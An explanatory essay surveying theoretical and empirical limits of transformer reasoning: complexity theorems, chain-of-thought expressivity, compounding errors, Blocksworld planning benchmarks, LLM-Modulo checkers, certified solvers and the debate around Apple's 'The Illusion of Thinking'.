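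With 96 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, the capacity is 198,144 bits, and the theorem starts to apply at about 14,400 people. At 20,000 people, it implies an error rate of at least 10% on random lists. GPT-3's context window was 2,048 tokens, so a list that long would not have fit.

The limit also disappears with a second layer, which can look up Helen after the first has found her name. For models with several layers, Peng and colleagues relied on another unproved assumption, that L and NL, two classes of problems defined by memory use, are different. They believed that their theorem "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures in *Faith and Fate*. But the theorem is about evaluating arbitrary circuits described in the prompt, which is harder than multiplication because multiplication follows a single fixed procedure.

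Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, then removed the need for such assumptions. They constructed a task that chains L lookups and proved that a transformer with L layers can do it only if its width grows as some power of the input's length, while one with an extra layer needs only a very small width. Quanta Magazine's summary was that "some compositional problems will always be beyond the ability of transformer-based LLMs". It left out that a transformer can solve every one of these problems with an extra layer, or with a single layer if it writes down the result of each lookup.

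### What written steps add

The proofs above cover models that answer immediately. With a chain of thought, the depth of the computation grows with the number of tokens the model writes.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations. They kept the numbers small by replacing each result with its remainder after division by a fixed prime. Under a standard assumption, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve either task in one pass at every length. But a transformer can solve problems of any length if it writes out the solution one operation at a time. It needs only five layers for the expressions and four for the equations, and its width doesn't have to grow with the problem.

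In their experiments, which included two dynamic-programming problems, transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could handle inputs longer than any in training. Dziri and colleagues had found no such generalization to longer inputs when they fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked steps. A proof that a network could carry out a procedure does not show that the network will learn it, and these two results suggest that learning it depends heavily on how the network is trained.

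How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for inputs of n tokens, under standard assumptions and with slight changes to the usual architecture:

| Steps written | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more. It still cannot always tell whether one-way links lead from one point in a network to another |
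| About n | Imitate any machine that reads its input once with a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Solve the problem of one-way links |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, similarly proved that a transformer that writes T steps can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to compute in parallel, and a single layer could learn it without written steps. The other three, including repeatedly squaring a number, seem to require sequential operations. On these, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed, while a few layers were enough with written steps.

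Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that no fixed limit on steps is enough for every problem. For any reasonable limit of at least n steps, where n is the input length, raising that limit to a power slightly above 1 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before.

### A 9×9 grid and larger ones

These theorems leave open whether a language model can solve 9×9 sudoku. They show that for every fixed depth, the model fails at some input size, but they usually don't identify that size. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers may easily solve the same problems when inputs are short. Like NP-completeness results, these theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so a model could still solve every grid of a given size.

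A theorem about transformers may apply only to inputs far longer than any used in practice. For a two-layer transformer, Chen and colleagues' theorem applies when the number of heads times their dimension times the precision is at most n^(1/256), where n is the input length in tokens. Even if that product were only 1,000, far below the 198,144 or so in the example above, the input would have to be at least 10⁷⁶⁸ tokens long for the theorem to apply.

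The theorems do imply that larger grids can require more working. If a model solves by elimination and writes down each digit it rules out, its working could be about 21 times as long for a 25×25 grid as for a 9×9 grid, even if the puzzle never requires a guess. The smaller grid has 9³ = 729 combinations of cell and digit, while the larger has 25³ = 15,625.

Puzzles that require guessing could take far more steps. If the number of steps grows as a fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve only problems in P. If P differs from NP, the hardest sudoku puzzles will eventually exceed any token budget that grows this way as grids get larger, though many large grids may still be easy. Norvig's program has the same limitation, but in computing time instead of tokens.

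### Errors that compound

A separate argument uses only probability. If a model gets each step right with probability p and all n steps must be right, its chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. At 99% per step, that is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000. Dziri and colleagues proved more general results of this kind. It is natural to apply the formula to the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

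The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a model applies the right method without mistakes on 90% of problems and gets 10% of the steps wrong on the rest. It still gets 99% of all steps right, but it solves about 90% of the 100-step problems instead of 37%.

Real errors have patterns. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B wrote a wrong tens digit, the digit was correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. They also note that each digit a model writes depends on the digits before it.

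The formula further assumes that no error is ever corrected. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, and let c be the chance of getting back on track after one. The chance sₙ of being right after n steps is then

sₙ = (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

The first term covers a model that was right and stayed right, and the second a model that was wrong and recovered. With ε = 1%, this gives:

| Chance of recovery at each step | Right after 100 steps | Right after 1,000 steps |
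|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If a model can recover from errors at all, its accuracy levels off at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues include c in one of their proofs but argue that it should be much smaller than ε, because a model that continues from a wrong number will rarely reach the right one by chance. That is reasonable for a model that never rereads its working, but one that does can do better, especially in sudoku, where a wrong digit often leads to a visible contradiction. In their own data on four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the working, so an early error need not ruin the result. They took this as a sign of memorization, which may be right, but multiplying the accuracies of the steps would still have underestimated the final score.

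Even without correction, the formula sets no fixed limit on how many steps a model can complete. A model can complete about 0.69/ε steps half the time, which is 69 steps at a 1% error rate and about 690 at 0.1%. A long proof at 99% accuracy per step, with no corrections, would almost certainly fail, but Bolton and colleagues mention that language models have since produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

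### Do the theorems matter in practice?

There is a serious case that the proven limits matter in practice. Peng and colleagues argue that lower bounds of this kind tend to overestimate what a transformer can do. Their proof allows a layer to pack information into its bits as efficiently as possible, whereas real attention only takes weighted averages, so real models could start to fail at much smaller sizes than the theorem guarantees. Merrill and Sabharwal add that the limit comes from parallelism, which makes transformers practical to train at great scale. Any equally parallel architecture would probably have a similar limit, and making the model wider would not remove it. Designers of recursive networks have used the same limit to promote their own approach. GPT-5's score of 14.2% on multiplication without much reasoning is at most suggestive evidence for the limit, because multiplication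 is in TC⁰, a class of problems that the limit does not rule out.

The best reply is that the strongest limits apply to a model that answers without writing intermediate steps, and nobody has to use it that way. When it can write them, the main remaining limit is time. Le and colleagues present their result as a counterpart of the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved for ordinary computers in 1965. That theorem means that for any given time limit, some problems need more time, and nobody takes it as evidence that computers cannot solve puzzles.

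The reply is decisive for forecasting whether a model will ever solve a given puzzle, unless the test forbids writing out intermediate steps. The theorems have a stronger case on how much computation a solution needs, since Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

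## The claim that language models cannot plan without an external checker

Even if a model could provably solve a problem by writing out its steps, real models may not. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued from experiments that they do not. From 2022 on, he and his colleagues tested successive language models on simple planning problems. They concluded that the models could suggest plausible plans but could not tell whether a plan worked, so an outside program had to check it. Newer models plan far better than this argument suggested they would, though they still cannot guarantee that a plan is correct.

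### Blocksworld and its renamed version

Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle with a table, some colored blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. (Apple's researchers later used a version of it in *The Illusion of Thinking*.) Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, turned it into a test for language models. Each prompt explains the rules in English, shows one solved problem and sets another. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan has four steps:

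1. Unstack the yellow block from the orange block.
2. Put down the yellow block.
3. Pick up the orange block.
4. Stack the orange block on the red block.

GPT-4's plan took six steps because it also moved the red block off the blue one. It still counted as correct, since the main test accepts any plan that works.

To check a plan, a short program translates the model's sentences into formal commands and passes them to VAL, a standard plan validator. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which are true after it. To put down a block, for example, the hand must be holding it, and afterward the hand is empty and the block is on the table. VAL applies the actions in order and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or the final arrangement doesn't match the goal. This requires no search, like checking a finished sudoku. A plan that started by picking up the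 orange block would fail immediately, because the yellow block is on top of it.

Language models have read a great deal about stacking blocks, so a correct plan might come from memory. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore wrote Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules under misleading names:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Put down a block | Succumb an object |
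| Stack a block on another | Overcome an object from another |
| Unstack a block from another | Feast an object from another |
| The block has nothing on top of it | Province object |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| Block A is on block B | Object A craves object B |

The prompt still states every precondition and effect, so it contains all the information a solver needs. Another version replaces the names with random strings of characters. Ordinary planning programs ignore what names mean, so these changes don't affect them.

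### Scores in the GPT-4 period

In 2023 GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems and 4.3% of the Mystery versions. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write down the state of the blocks before and after each action. Its Blocksworld score rose only to 35.6%, although its Mystery score rose to 9%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems, which raised its score from 1% to about 20%, yet they took this as a sign that fine-tuning has little effect.

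An earlier paper with nearly the same title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), gives a preliminary human score of 70% for finding the shortest plan. GPT-4 later scored 33% on that task.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best model by mid-2024, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but at most 3.5% of the Mystery ones. A drop this large suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar wording, though people might also do worse if "pick up" became "attack".

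### Kambhampati's argument

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that these results occur because language models retrieve plans approximately from memory. On this view, a model can list the actions a task usually involves, which is enough for a rough wedding plan that doesn't have to be followed exactly, but it cannot reliably order them so that each action is possible and none undoes another.

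One of their reasons resembles the theorems about transformers. Because a model spends the same time on every token, they thought it could not be reasoning in any principled way. In a footnote, they dismissed the reply that a model can write out intermediate steps, saying that this changes the prompt or the training. Dismissing it was a mistake for anyone using the argument to predict later systems, because companies were free to change both.

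They also argued that a model cannot fix its bad plans by checking them. Checking takes less computation than planning, but this only helps a system that actually carries out the check. A model that retrieves plausible plans would retrieve plausible criticisms too. In their experiments on graph coloring, where linked points must have different colors, GPT-4 was no better at checking answers than at producing them. Asking it to criticize and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct coloring and finished with a wrong one. They allowed that training a model on corrections as well as correct answers might make it a better critic.

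Their remedy, which they call LLM-Modulo, gives the checking to other programs:

1. The model proposes a plan.
2. Programs called critics examine it. VAL can check correctness, while other critics, which may themselves be language models, judge matters such as style.
3. If a correctness critic objects, a controller turns the objections into a new prompt. It may simply tell the model to try again, or it may list one error or all of them.
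4. The loop continues until every correctness critic accepts a plan or the rounds run out.

Any plan the system produces is valid if the critics have the rules right, but it produces one only if the model proposes a good plan. With VAL as the critic, accuracy rose to 82% on a sample of the Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. It rose to 70% on Logistics, a set of problems about moving packages by truck and plane, where GPT-4 alone had scored 14%. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a correct plan.

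A conventional planning program would have solved all of these problems without a language model. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this and recommend the loop for problems that such programs cannot represent, such as planning a trip with loosely stated preferences.

### The test of o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes a long private chain of thought before it answers. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week:

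| Test of o1-preview | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% solved |
| Mystery Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 52.8% solved |
| The same problems with random strings as names | 37.3% solved |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks, shortest plans of 20–40 steps | 23.6% solved |
| Blocksworld problems with no solution | 27% recognized as impossible |

o1-preview gave a full plan for 54% of the impossible problems. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The planning program Fast Downward solved every solvable problem in the three small sets, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that o1-preview's hidden reasoning stopped getting longer as problems got harder. They suggested that OpenAI had capped its length, which may have lowered the scores.

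"LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" kept the earlier conclusion by classing o1 as a large reasoning model, fundamentally different from a language model. This had some basis, since OpenAI had trained o1 differently and had not disclosed its design. But the paper's best guess was that o1 combined a modified GPT-4o with reinforcement learning (training by reward) that taught it to produce useful chains of thought. The category matters little to someone who wants to know what the next product will do, and anyone who had used the February 2024 paper to predict that would have been wrong by September.

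In the longer *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview solved 94% of Logistics problems, and 52% when the names in them were randomized. They now described such models as much better, though still fallible, proposers of plans for the LLM-Modulo loop.

### Newer models against planning programs

The old PlanBench problems are too easy for current models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and the validator VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. A later revision of the paper added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

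| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won the 2023 competition's track for finding any valid plan, the same task the language models had. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it overall, but in only four of the eight domains. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

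Random names still make planning harder for the models, but much less than they once did. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognized the original puzzle from its structure in four domains, but never in the other four. If recognition explained the good results, random names should have reduced the model's performance more in the domains it did not recognize. Instead, it solved a net seven fewer problems in each group, out of 104 in the recognized domains and 141 in the others.

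The models also produced very long plans. GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan in Miconic, a domain about running an elevator. If each step had carried an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of success would have been about 3 in 100 million.

Some of these problems require less search than their length suggests. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, a well-known method that never needs backtracking. Mistakes matter more in Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, because a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems, while Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner, solved 22. Conventional planners are also much better at finding the shortest plan, and they use far less computing power.

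### Which parts of the argument survived

Corrêa and colleagues' results contradict the claim that language models cannot produce working plans by themselves. They also undermine the explanation that the models merely retrieve plans, because much of the evidence for it was the collapse in performance on renamed problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning on the renamed problems than on the ordinary ones, so it spent more time on the harder problems even though each token took about the same time.

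It is harder to say whether models can now check their own plans. A model that writes a correct plan of several hundred steps must be keeping track of the blocks somehow, but this is only indirect evidence that it can check its work. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues against Kambhampati's view and tests self-criticism without an outside checker on Blocksworld and a Mystery version. Models may also have become better at recognizing impossible problems. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent built on OpenAI's o3 identified all the impossible Blocksworld scenarios, but unlike o1-preview, it had tools and a simulated table to work with.

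Language models still cannot guarantee that their plans are valid. When Scorpion Maidu runs out of time, it returns nothing, whereas a language model may return a plan that looks fine but fails at step 90. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to identify Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 valid plans, and anyone using the model without VAL would need another way to check its plans.

The claim that language models cannot plan without an external checker could mean that they cannot find correct plans, which is now false for a wide range of problems. It could also mean that they cannot certify that their plans are correct. That is true, but it is also true of people, who found the shortest plan only 70% of the time in the early human test.

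### The argument for certified answers

In *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) base their case on guaranteed correctness. They argue that designers should combine networks with exact programs when three conditions hold: the rules are strict and can be written down, checking a solution takes little computation compared with finding one, and mistakes have serious consequences. Sudoku meets the first two conditions, and staff scheduling often meets all three.

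High accuracy does not show which answers are wrong. If 99.9% of the 10,000 timetables a network produces obey every rule, about ten break at least one, and finding them requires a checker.

In the system that Kong and colleagues propose, a network suggests an answer and a checker tests it. If the answer breaks a rule, the checker reports where, such as two cells in row 3 that hold the same digit, and the network tries again. If the network still fails after a fixed number of attempts, an exact solver takes over, so every final answer has either passed the check or come from the solver. The solver can also establish that no solution exists, which a loop that relies on VAL alone cannot do because VAL only tests individual plans.

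The solver's guarantee applies only to the problem it is given. If the network misreads a digit in a photograph of a puzzle, the solver will return a correct solution to a different puzzle.

Their figures also weaken the practical case for this arrangement on ordinary sudoku. Tdoku, the exact solver they cite, needs only about 42 microseconds even on the hardest puzzles, while the network takes roughly 10 milliseconds per puzzle. Yet they describe the network as the fast path and the exact solver as the fallback. The fastest certified system would use only the exact solver. A network is useful when the puzzle is given as a picture or a description in words, or when the exact solver is slow.

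The evidence from other fields is mixed. In a delivery-routing problem, repeated refinement cut the share of routes that broke a rule from 38.22% to 0.03%. In programming, feedback from tests raised GPT-4's score from 80% to 91%, but GPT-4 wrote those tests itself, and a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. In theorem proving, one system scored about 53% with a single attempt, while another that has every step checked scored 95.08%. Some of that difference may come from the systems themselves rather than the checking.

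The argument is sound for many practical purposes, and there is little reason to skip checking when it takes almost no effort. But the argument is advice about how to build a system, not a forecast of scores.

### Networks that guide exact solvers

A network can also help an exact solver search. In Bertram and colleagues' G-RRM system, a recursive network takes in the whole sudoku and scores every digit in every cell. A backtracking program then picks the cell with the fewest possible digits, as Norvig's program does, and tries those digits from highest score to lowest. Because the network never removes an option, poor scores can slow the search but cannot make the program miss a solution.

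Bertram and colleagues also tried the network with two satisfiability solvers, Glucose and CaDiCaL. Here the network's preferred grid supplies the first guess for each of the puzzle's true-or-false statements. The network had trained on 1,000 puzzles, and alone it solved 91.1% of the 9×9 test set. The median solving times were:

| Solver on 9×9 puzzles | Alone | With the network's hints | Speedup |
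|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking program in Python | 20.5 ms | 0.62 ms | 33.3 times |
| Glucose | 0.35 ms | 0.21 ms | 1.7 times |
| CaDiCaL | 5.5 ms | 5.4 ms | Not statistically significant |

CaDiCaL gained nothing because it spends most of its time on setup and bookkeeping, not on search. For the other two solvers, the improvement came from puzzles the network had already solved correctly. When the network's grid contained any error, none of the solvers became significantly faster. Backtracking's worst case rose from about 192,000 dead ends to 556,000, because the network was usually confident even when it was wrong.

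These times leave out the network's own computation. The hints save Glucose about 0.14 milliseconds on a typical 9×9 puzzle, so the network would have to take less time than that to produce an overall saving. The hints are more likely to help on large problems where search takes minutes or hours, but the experiments do not yet show this. On 16×16 grids the network solved only 22% of puzzles, and Glucose's overall speedup was not statistically significant.

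Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà (2026), in *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku*, used a solver as a critic instead. They showed GPT-5.5 pictures of 200 sudoku puzzles and asked for complete grids. GPT-5.5 solved 22.5% when told only whether its answer was valid, and 36.5% when a solver found the largest set of its digits that could all be right together and marked the rest as errors. This feedback is generous, because in a puzzle with one solution, a critic that tests digits against the rules and the printed givens has in effect solved the puzzle. GPT-5.5 still failed on most puzzles, so a reliable critic does not ensure that the model will solve the puzzle.

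The rules can also be built into the network. Konathala and colleagues designed a layer that converts the programmer's rules in advance into limits on each successive output. On 30×30 maps from the game Warcraft, every path it produced was valid, compared with fewer than 7% for methods that only approximate the rules. An outside checker is therefore only one way to guarantee that outputs follow the rules, though someone still has to write the rules down even when they are built into the network.

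### Whether a solver program counts

Researchers disagree about whether a language model that writes and runs a program like Norvig's has solved the sudoku.

In 2023 Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that when a model translates a problem into formal language and a planning program solves it, the result provides no evidence about the model's own ability to plan. They were equally wary of experiments in which a person keeps pointing out errors until the model gets the plan right, because the person may be doing the planning. By this standard, writing a sudoku solver shows that a model can program but not that it can solve the puzzle itself, because the computer does the search.

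The other view is that the model deserves credit because it received a puzzle and returned the right answer without anyone's help. To write the solver, it had to understand the rules, choose a method and express it exactly, and we would normally give a person credit for that. The case for crediting the model is weaker when it only calls a solver that someone else wrote, and weaker still when researchers have built the solver into the harness and the model has no choice about using it.

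Tools do not guarantee success either. According to Kong and colleagues, a model with a solver can still fail by answering without calling the solver, describing the problem to it incorrectly, or ignoring its result. The o3 agent in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* solved only 60% to 80% of the solvable Blocksworld scenarios, even with tools for acting on the simulated blocks.

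The two views answer different forecasting questions. Here are two that sound alike:

- Will a commercial AI system that can run code solve at least 95 of 100 new 9×9 sudokus by the end of next year?
- Will a language model do so by then using only its own chain of thought?

If the question is whether a commercial system can plan, a solver program counts as part of the system, and a poor score without tools is almost irrelevant. The same applies to a company that wants a valid staff rota, since it does not care which component did the search. A solver's work does not count when the question is whether a model can plan using chain of thought. That question matters more for claims about what transformers can learn, and for tasks such as planning a negotiation, where nobody can write down rules exact enough for a solver. Corrêa and colleagues turned tools off, so their scores are evidence about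 what the models can do with their own reasoning, and probably understate what the same models could do with a planning program.

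## Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies to it

Nine months after o1-preview's results on Blocksworld, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about language models without tools. It reported that the newest reasoning models scored zero on simple puzzles once the puzzles were large enough. Critics soon noticed that some of the puzzles had no solution. That was a serious mistake, but it explains only some of the failures.

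### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues distrusted standard math tests because a model may have seen the answers in training. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 while the models did worse, which suggests that the 2024 problems may have leaked into the training data. The researchers therefore used four puzzles, which they made harder by adding disks, checkers, people or blocks:

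| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers on a row with one empty space. Checkers only go forward, by sliding into the space or jumping over one checker of the other color | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Get N actors and their N agents across a river. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs |
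| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of blocks into one, in a set order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

In River Crossing, the boat held two people when there were two or three pairs and three people when there were more.

"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with their ordinary counterparts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and DeepSeek-V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The paper also included OpenAI's o3-mini in tests that did not require reading a model's reasoning. The researchers scored 25 attempts at each puzzle size. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, even if a shorter solution existed.

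### Where the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to about the size where they began to fail. After that they wrote less, although most had plenty of their token budget left. The decline was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a basic limit on how these models use extra computation.

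"The Illusion of Thinking" also tested the models with a solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, yet the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. In response to critics, Apple's researchers reported the same result for Checker Jumping.

The Checker Jumping result is weak evidence, however, because the "algorithm" in that prompt is a backtracking search through every possible move. A model that followed it would have had to write out the whole search. The Tower of Hanoi method does specify every move, though a model must keep track of many unfinished subtasks to follow it.

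The paper also describes "overthinking", in which a model finds the answer early and keeps going. In one example, Claude solved a two-disk tower and then repeated the solution six times. The prompt probably caused some of this, because Claude wrote that the description of the goal seemed to contain a typo and kept checking how to read it.

### Apple's conclusion and Marcus's

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They acknowledged that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. They also tested only models from early 2025, while "fundamental barriers" comes close to a prediction about later models.

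The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, went much further. If a billion-dollar system could not solve a puzzle that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957, he wrote, the chances that models like Claude or o3 would reach artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote". He expected language models to remain useful for the next decade, especially for programming and brainstorming, but not to lead directly to AI that could transform society for the good.

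His case rests on an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize to new examples that resemble their training data but tend to break down on examples that do not. That year he demonstrated such failures in early networks on simple math and sentence prediction. In 1999 he reported that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that the networks of the time could not. On this view, a model that solves a four-disk tower may look as if it has learned the general method when it has not.

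Apple's results are compatible with this argument but do not really test it, because outsiders don't know what the models trained on. The Tower of Hanoi is also an odd example of unfamiliar material, since code for solving it is freely available on the web, as Marcus himself notes. Shojaee and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why Claude almost always solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. They suggested that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web, which is plausible but still a guess.

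Marcus himself raised the objection that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replied that people invented computers to do such tedious work reliably, and that a general AI should combine human flexibility with a computer's reliability. That is a reasonable goal for AI, but most people would not count as generally intelligent by that standard either. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, gave Marcus a different answer. He said that the models' reasoning did not look logical, since they failed even when given the method, and that the Apple team was not arguing that models lack intelligence because they have limits.

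The programmer Simon Willison reacted more mildly in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. After skimming Apple's paper, he saw it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

To move N disks, a solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2ᴺ − 1. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimated that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. If errors are independent and the model never corrects one, the numbers are:

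| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect run at 99.99% accuracy per move | Chance at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 90% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 66% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 44% | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 4% | Almost 0 |

With a budget of 64,000 tokens, a model can list the Tower of Hanoi moves for 12 disks but not for 13. At 15 disks the list needs about five times the budget, so the model could only score zero. Apple's prompt also told the models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning. A model that wrote the list once in its reasoning and again in its answer would have needed about 82,000 tokens for 12 disks. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all towers with more than 12 disks from the paper.

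But a small, constant risk of error does not explain the failures on shorter towers. If every move has the same independent risk, adding a disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. According to Marcus's reading of Apple's chart, Claude solved the seven-disk tower a little less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk tower almost never. Squaring 80% gives 64%, so Claude should have solved most eight-disk towers.

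The position of the first error supports the same conclusion. Claude usually completed all 127 moves of the seven-disk puzzle, but with eight disks the models typically went wrong around move 40 or 50. Claude's error rate per move must have risen sharply between seven disks and eight.

### Why six pairs cannot cross

Apple's original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen pointed out that these puzzles have no solution, and the models received zeros for not solving them.

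To see why, suppose there are agents on both banks. An actor whose own agent is on the other bank would be with another actor's agent, which the rules forbid. So each bank must contain only complete pairs. A boat for three can carry one complete pair across, but then a complete pair has to bring it back, which leaves each bank with as many pairs as before.

The group can get around this only at the beginning and the end. While all the agents are still on the first bank, the actors can cross freely, and then up to three agents can cross together to join their own actors. This puts at most three pairs on the far bank. One pair has to take the boat back, which leaves two. (If all the agents go back instead, the group is at the first stage again.) At the end, up to three remaining agents can cross together and leave their actors to follow later. Two pairs plus three makes five, so six pairs cannot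 all cross.

Any number of pairs can cross in a boat that holds four. Two pairs cross and one returns, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side.

Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the River Crossing results to five pairs or fewer. The six-pair puzzle they had used has no solution, but their explanation to critics is oddly indirect. They write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, where a boat for four becomes the best choice.

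### A joke that became a rebuttal

The best-known reply, dated June 10, 2025, began as a joke. Lawsen wrote it with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, which did most of the writing. Claude was originally listed as an author under the name C. Opus, but the site that hosts the paper does not allow AI authors, so the current version lists only Lawsen.

The reply went viral, and many readers took it for a serious refutation. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later explained that it was a joke filled with errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen called it "obvious satire". Lawsen recalled realising "I'd messed up" after learning from a researcher that real conference submissions are often about as good as the reply.

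Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used the joke to dismiss the AI enthusiasts who had relied on it. Others continued to treat it as research. A third paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, called it "compelling" in its abstract (reprinted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning*, 2025). Nine months later, Pushkin and Abbé cited one of its experiments as evidence in *LEAD* (2026).

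Lawsen's reply was a joke, but several of its arguments are sound. The point about River Crossing is correct, and the models had no room to list all the moves for the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, whereas finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard. The Blocks World prompt that Lawsen quotes asked for the "minimum" sequence of moves, although the scoring accepted any sequence that worked. The revised Apple paper prints this prompt without the word "minimum".

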